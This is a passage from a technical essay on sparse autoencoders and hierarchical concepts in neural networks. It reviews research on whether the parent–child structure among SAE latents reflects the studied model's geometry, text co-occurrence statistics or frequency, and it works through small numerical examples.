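| Android | Phones, operating systems, cities in California |

The meta-SAE's directions closely resembled those of latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with the nearest directions from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. So a large dictionary can contain a latent for Einstein whose direction is partly a sum of more general directions that a smaller dictionary represents separately.

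Some of these parts are parent concepts, since Einstein was a scientist and famous, but others are only associations, since Android isn't a Californian city. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these descriptions omit much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, but the four wrong answers were random latents, which were probably easy to rule out.

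Decoder directions can therefore preserve traces of parents that would not appear in a coverage graph. If the Einstein latent already supplies the "scientist" direction, a separate scientist latent doesn't need to fire, and the graph will have no link between them. In the Matryoshka SAE of Wittenmayer and colleagues, by contrast, the latent for baked potatoes fires together with a more general potato latent, and its own direction holds only what the general one leaves out. The word closest to that direction alone was "Inspiron", the name of a laptop. Adding the parent latent's direction produced a sensible label.

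## Could the hierarchy already be in the model being studied?

The activations that an SAE trains on may already group related concepts together. For example, CLIP's vectors for corgis and poodles may share a component that its vectors for teapots lack. An SAE could then learn a dog latent from CLIP but not from a model without that component, even if both models process the same images. If training-data frequency alone determined the hierarchy, switching to another model or layer would not change it, as long as the SAE's training data and design stayed the same.

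### Animal, dog and corgi as vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out how a model's vectors should be arranged if they reflect how concepts are related. They studied the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation vector by that token's unembedding vector. On their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different animals. A vector that also favoured dogs over cats would partly represent "dog".

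This definition has a geometric consequence. Adding a vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by the product of that vector with the difference between their unembedding vectors. For the odds between "dog" and "cat" to stay the same, both must have the same product with the animal vector. So every animal word has the same product with it, and with a suitable choice of origin every other word has a product of zero. A dog vector then consists of the animal vector plus a step perpendicular to it:

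animal · (dog − animal) = 0

Some invented numbers show the pattern:

- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- dog = (2, 1.5, 0)
- corgi = (2, 1.5, 1)

The step from animal to dog is (0, 1.5, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. The step from dog to corgi is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both the dog vector and the previous step. The concept vectors themselves are far from perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 between animal and dog and 0.93 between dog and corgi. A poodle vector with a breed component of length 1 in a fourth dimension would have a cosine similarity of 0.86 with corgi.

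The steps play the same role as the perpendicular parent and child directions in the earlier examples, so absorption still lowers the loss. A single corgi latent at a strength of about 2.69 rebuilds the corgi vector just as exactly as three latents, one for each step, but more sparsely. The standard loss therefore doesn't favour a hierarchical dictionary even when the model is perfectly hierarchical.

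Park and colleagues point out that latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have strongly overlapping directions, which may be hard to disentangle, whereas latents for the steps between these concepts would be easier to separate. The hierarchical SAE with a small SAE behind each parent copies this arrangement.

### What a shared direction adds to frequency

The earlier family with five children shows why the model's geometry matters. The best general latent removed 0.12 of squared error, while a latent for one child removed only 0.08, because every activation in the family contained the parent's direction.

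Now suppose the model has no direction for the parent and gives each child only its own perpendicular direction of length 1. The frequencies stay the same. A latent pointing equally along all five children removes a fifth of the error on the family's 10% of inputs, or 0.02. A latent for one child removes all the error on that child's 2% of inputs, which is also 0.02. The general latent no longer has an advantage in reconstruction, and it incurs a larger sparsity penalty because it fires five times as often.

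So a common parent concept gets a general latent only if the model's representations of its special cases share a direction. This is a serious problem for the frequency-only account, because its best argument, that small dictionaries favour general concepts for being common, assumes the model already has that shared direction.

### The WordNet test

To see whether a real model has this geometry, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of meanings. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B. After rescaling the unembedding vectors so that they varied equally in all directions, they estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words.

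The other 30% of the words scored close to 1 on their category's vector, as the theory predicts, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. In another test, they added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the model's activations. The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words fell by only 0.06. The reptile–mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so some pairs shifted much more than the average.

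The cosine similarity between a parent vector and the step to its child was also close to 0. That could be chance, because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The researchers therefore replaced the true parent with a random category, which moved the similarity far from 0. This control is weaker than it looks, because almost any unrelated pair would give a similarity far from 0. If two vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the similarity between one and the step from it to the other is −0.71.

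Shuffling the vectors was more informative. When the researchers used all the words in each category, the steps remained perpendicular even after shuffling, because a child category's words also belong to its parent. They then drew 70% of the words separately for each category, so that a child's sample no longer fell entirely within its parent's. The real vectors still gave a similarity near 0, but the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. The evidence for perpendicular steps rests mainly on this difference.

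*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular steps arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. A longer LessWrong post under the same title reports that the rescaled unembedding vectors of an untrained model show the same geometry, which agrees with the first shuffling test. The results for held-out words are harder to dismiss, as is the similarity between siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", which disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. Similarities between related concepts are therefore better evidence than the perpendicular steps that the model represents how those concepts are related.

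Park and colleagues' method works only for the final layer and for concepts that single tokens can express, but most SAEs read from earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers and names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", an example of "baseball player". It found that a linear map can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a specific one, according to Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). Some hierarchical structure therefore seems to exist in the layers that SAEs usually read from.

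### Forty layers, the same images

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the representation while keeping the data fixed. They trained 40 ReLU SAEs on ImageNet, one for each layer of DINOv2. Each SAE had 12,288 latents and took as input the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are also WordNet categories. For each latent, Olson and colleagues listed the classes on which it fired and found the smallest WordNet category that contained them all. They then computed two measures:

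- The height is the average number of steps in WordNet from the listed classes up to that category. A greater height means a more general category.
- The ontological coverage is the share of the category's ImageNet classes on which the latent fired. (This differs from activation coverage, which compares two latents.)

One latent at layer 24 fired on seven species of bird and had an ontological coverage of 0.119, which implies that the smallest category containing them has about 59 classes. Most other latents at that layer fired either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. Ontological coverage was higher in later layers. At layer 36, 90 latents fired on several classes and covered their category completely. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The paper's discussion credits early layers with the better alignment, but its results show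 the reverse.)

Chance is unlikely to explain the 90 latents. If every latent fired on two random classes, and 100 WordNet categories contained exactly two ImageNet classes, only two or three latents would match a category. Visual resemblance is a more plausible alternative, since whales look alike and so do warships. A latent could respond to that resemblance even if DINOv2 had learned nothing about taxonomy.

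All 40 SAEs trained on the same images, so the frequency of whales can't explain why whale latents appear at layer 36. They probably appear there because the class token contains almost no information about the image in early layers and gains it later. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the same L1 penalty produced a much lower L0 in early layers. It also covers only general latents, and Olson and colleagues didn't test whether a whale latent fires together with separate latents for orcas and grey whales.

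### Networks that have learned nothing

If a hierarchy comes from what the model learned, it should disappear when the model has random weights. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one isolates the effect of training, because both have the same architecture and process the same inputs.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on vectors from two trained models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, and from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They used the same 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity for each model.

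| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89–94% | 65–84% | 59–92% |
| Organ consistency of the best latents | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

The organ score is high when the images that most activate a latent show the same few organs. An SAE can reconstruct a random network's activations well even though the SAE's latents carry little information about anatomy. Classifiers based on these latents scored 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while those based on the best BiomedParse SAEs scored about 0.82.

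The images were the same in all three cases, so neither their statistics nor the architecture is enough to produce the organ-specific latents. However, BiomedParse's lowest score is no better than the lowest for random weights, so its advantage depends on the SAE's settings. The large gap between the two trained models shows that the latents also depend on what a model learned in training.

It is less clear whether training produced parents and children. In the selected BiomedParse SAE, the median latent in the first Matryoshka group fired on about 40,000 images, compared with 1,200 in the last group. Wesp and colleagues describe this as a coarse-to-fine organisation, but rarer latents needn't be special cases of more common ones. They also report that 2,610 (71%) of the 3,682 latents with above-chance organ consistency were in the last group. That group contains 75% of the dictionary, so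 organ concepts weren't clearly concentrated there.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, with a more surprising result. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several randomised versions. One replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third used the model's weights from before training.

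In many settings, especially with larger models, a language model's descriptions of the latents predicted when they fired about as well for random models as for trained ones. The prediction scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network can pass on sparse structure that was already in the text. Suppose an activation vector is x = D·z, where z lists the strengths of a few concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives W·x = (W·D)·z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few concepts active at the same strengths. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks can also increase this structure, but they didn't determine which effect matters more.

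However, latents from random models tended to fire on one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. This fits the calculation with the five children. If a network gives "corgi" and "poodle" unrelated random vectors, it contains no shared dog direction for a general latent to use.

The language-model study therefore shows that a network need not have learned a concept just because a person or a model can describe the corresponding latent. Heap and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on randomised ones. Neither study measured activation coverage. A direct test would train the same SAE on a trained model and on its randomised copy, using the same text, and compare how often general latents fire alongside the latents for their special cases.

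### Why broad distinctions come first

Frequency could partly explain the model's geometry. A language model learns from text, so a shared dog direction must come at least partly from how people write about dogs. If frequency contributes to that direction, it shapes the hierarchy one stage earlier, through the studied model's training data instead of the SAE's.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves a simple version of this problem exactly. The network in the paper has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, and it learns to list an item's properties. One example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each item has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals. To make the example symmetrical, suppose that all four grow and that both plants have roots, so each item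 has three properties.

A singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants 1.73, and the contrasts within each pair 1. A pattern with strength s takes a time of about

(τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

to learn, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small strength at which every pattern starts. Apart from the logarithm, the contrast between animals and plants takes only 58% as long as the one between canary and salmon. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, because that distinction accounts for more of the covariance in the data.

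All four items are equally frequent here, but "can move" is true of two items and "can fly" of only one. Broad properties are also more common, so this example doesn't separate frequency from covariance. A second example separates them by using three properties that are each true of exactly two items, coded as +1 where true and −1 where false.

| Which items have the properties | Strengths of the contrasts |
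|---|---|
| All three: canary and salmon | One of 3.46 |
| First: canary and salmon; second: canary and oak; third: canary and rose | Three of 2 |

Each property is true of half the items in both rows, so a list of how common each property is would be identical for the two. The properties are correlated only in the first row, and that is the only row where the network has a dominant distinction to learn early.

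Broad distinctions don't always come first, either. Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level, such as birds and fish, can have the largest singular value if the categories at that level differ enough from each other. They cite experiments in which people often learned middle-level categories first even though the researchers had tightly controlled frequency. The network's depth also matters, because a network with a single layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time from the same data.

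### Words that occur near their relatives

Nava and Wyart apply a similar idea to word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The vectors depend mainly on a statistic for each pair of words:

M = (P_ij − P_i · P_j) / [½ · (P_ij + P_i · P_j)]

Here P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words, and P_ij is how often they occur close together. Suppose each word makes up one in a thousand words of text. If they occurred together only by chance, they would form one in a million pairs, and M would be 0. If they form three in a million, M is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If both words become ten times as common and still occur together three times as often as chance predicts, M remains 1. M removes the effect of each word's own frequency, so any hierarchy based on M must come from something other than those frequencies.

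That something else is kinship. Nava and Wyart found that M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For a family of words for organisms, their fitted curve is

M ≈ 1.967 · e^(−1.235 · d)

where d is the number of steps. This gives about 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower".

They prove that, in a regular tree with such a decay, the main directions of variation among the word vectors separate the broad branches first and then the finer ones. For the seven words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the fitted curve gives a variance of about 2.7 for the contrast between plants and animals and about 1.8 for the contrast between birds and fish. The formula depends only on distances in the tree, so making "bird" more common would not change either number.

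To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled small trees of words from many parts of WordNet. In both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the main directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did when the words were shuffled. Vectors built only from the fitted curve also reproduced the nearly perpendicular steps that Park and colleagues found. A language model may therefore acquire this geometry without any mechanism specifically for hierarchies.

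The theory covers word2vec. Gemma's geometry resembles what the theory predicts, but there is still no explanation of why, based on how transformers learn. Nava and Wyart also excluded ambiguous words. A stronger test would change which words occur together in a model's training text while keeping each word's frequency fixed, and check whether the geometry changes as predicted.

If the theory is right, text statistics do produce much of the hierarchy, but the frequency-only account still needs revision because these statistics concern pairs of words and come from the studied model's training data. A standard SAE can get them only through the model, because its loss treats each activation vector separately and doesn't take into account that "corgi" appeared a few words before "dog". Even if the SAE's training text never mentions dogs and corgis close together, the model could still supply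 vectors for them that share a component.

Some of these relationships carry over to the SAE. According to *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), latents that tend to fire together also have directions that cluster far more than random geometry would predict. Like the clusters described earlier, these show which latents are related but not which are parents of others.

### What the encoder can pick out

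An SAE can't use a hierarchy in the activations if its encoder can't separate the levels. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem by looking at the region of activation space where a latent can fire. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if one such boundary separates it from everything else. If a model represents size along a single direction, for example, one latent can respond to large things, but none can respond only to medium-sized things.

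A TopK latent's region depends on the other latents and can have a more complicated shape. TopK has a different limitation, because it sets the same limit on active latents for every input, even though concepts can need different numbers. In the example with steps, "animal" needs one latent, "dog" two and "corgi" three. With k = 2, an SAE that has learned the steps must leave the breed out of its reconstruction of the corgi vector, which gives a squared error of 1. Using a single corgi latent avoids this error but leaves the animal and dog latents inactive. With k = 3, the steps fit, but the "animal" vector needs only one of the three latents allowed. BatchTopK suits such a hierarchy better because it limits only the average number of active latents per input across a batch.

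Hindupur and colleagues list hierarchical categories among the concepts that aren't linearly separable, citing Park and colleagues. This is odd, because in Park and colleagues' idealised geometry a single threshold along the animal vector separates animal words from all others, so a ReLU encoder can in principle represent an ideal hierarchy. Real activations may be messier than this ideal. Hindupur and colleagues also point to concepts that need several dimensions, such as the months of the year.

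In tests ranging from toy data to activations from real models, SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. SpaDE, a new design that allows for both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, recovered some that the others had missed. So the empty graph that matching pursuit produced on CLIP does not prove that CLIP lacks a hierarchy. Conversely, a gated SAE would have perfect activation coverage even on the activations of a random network.
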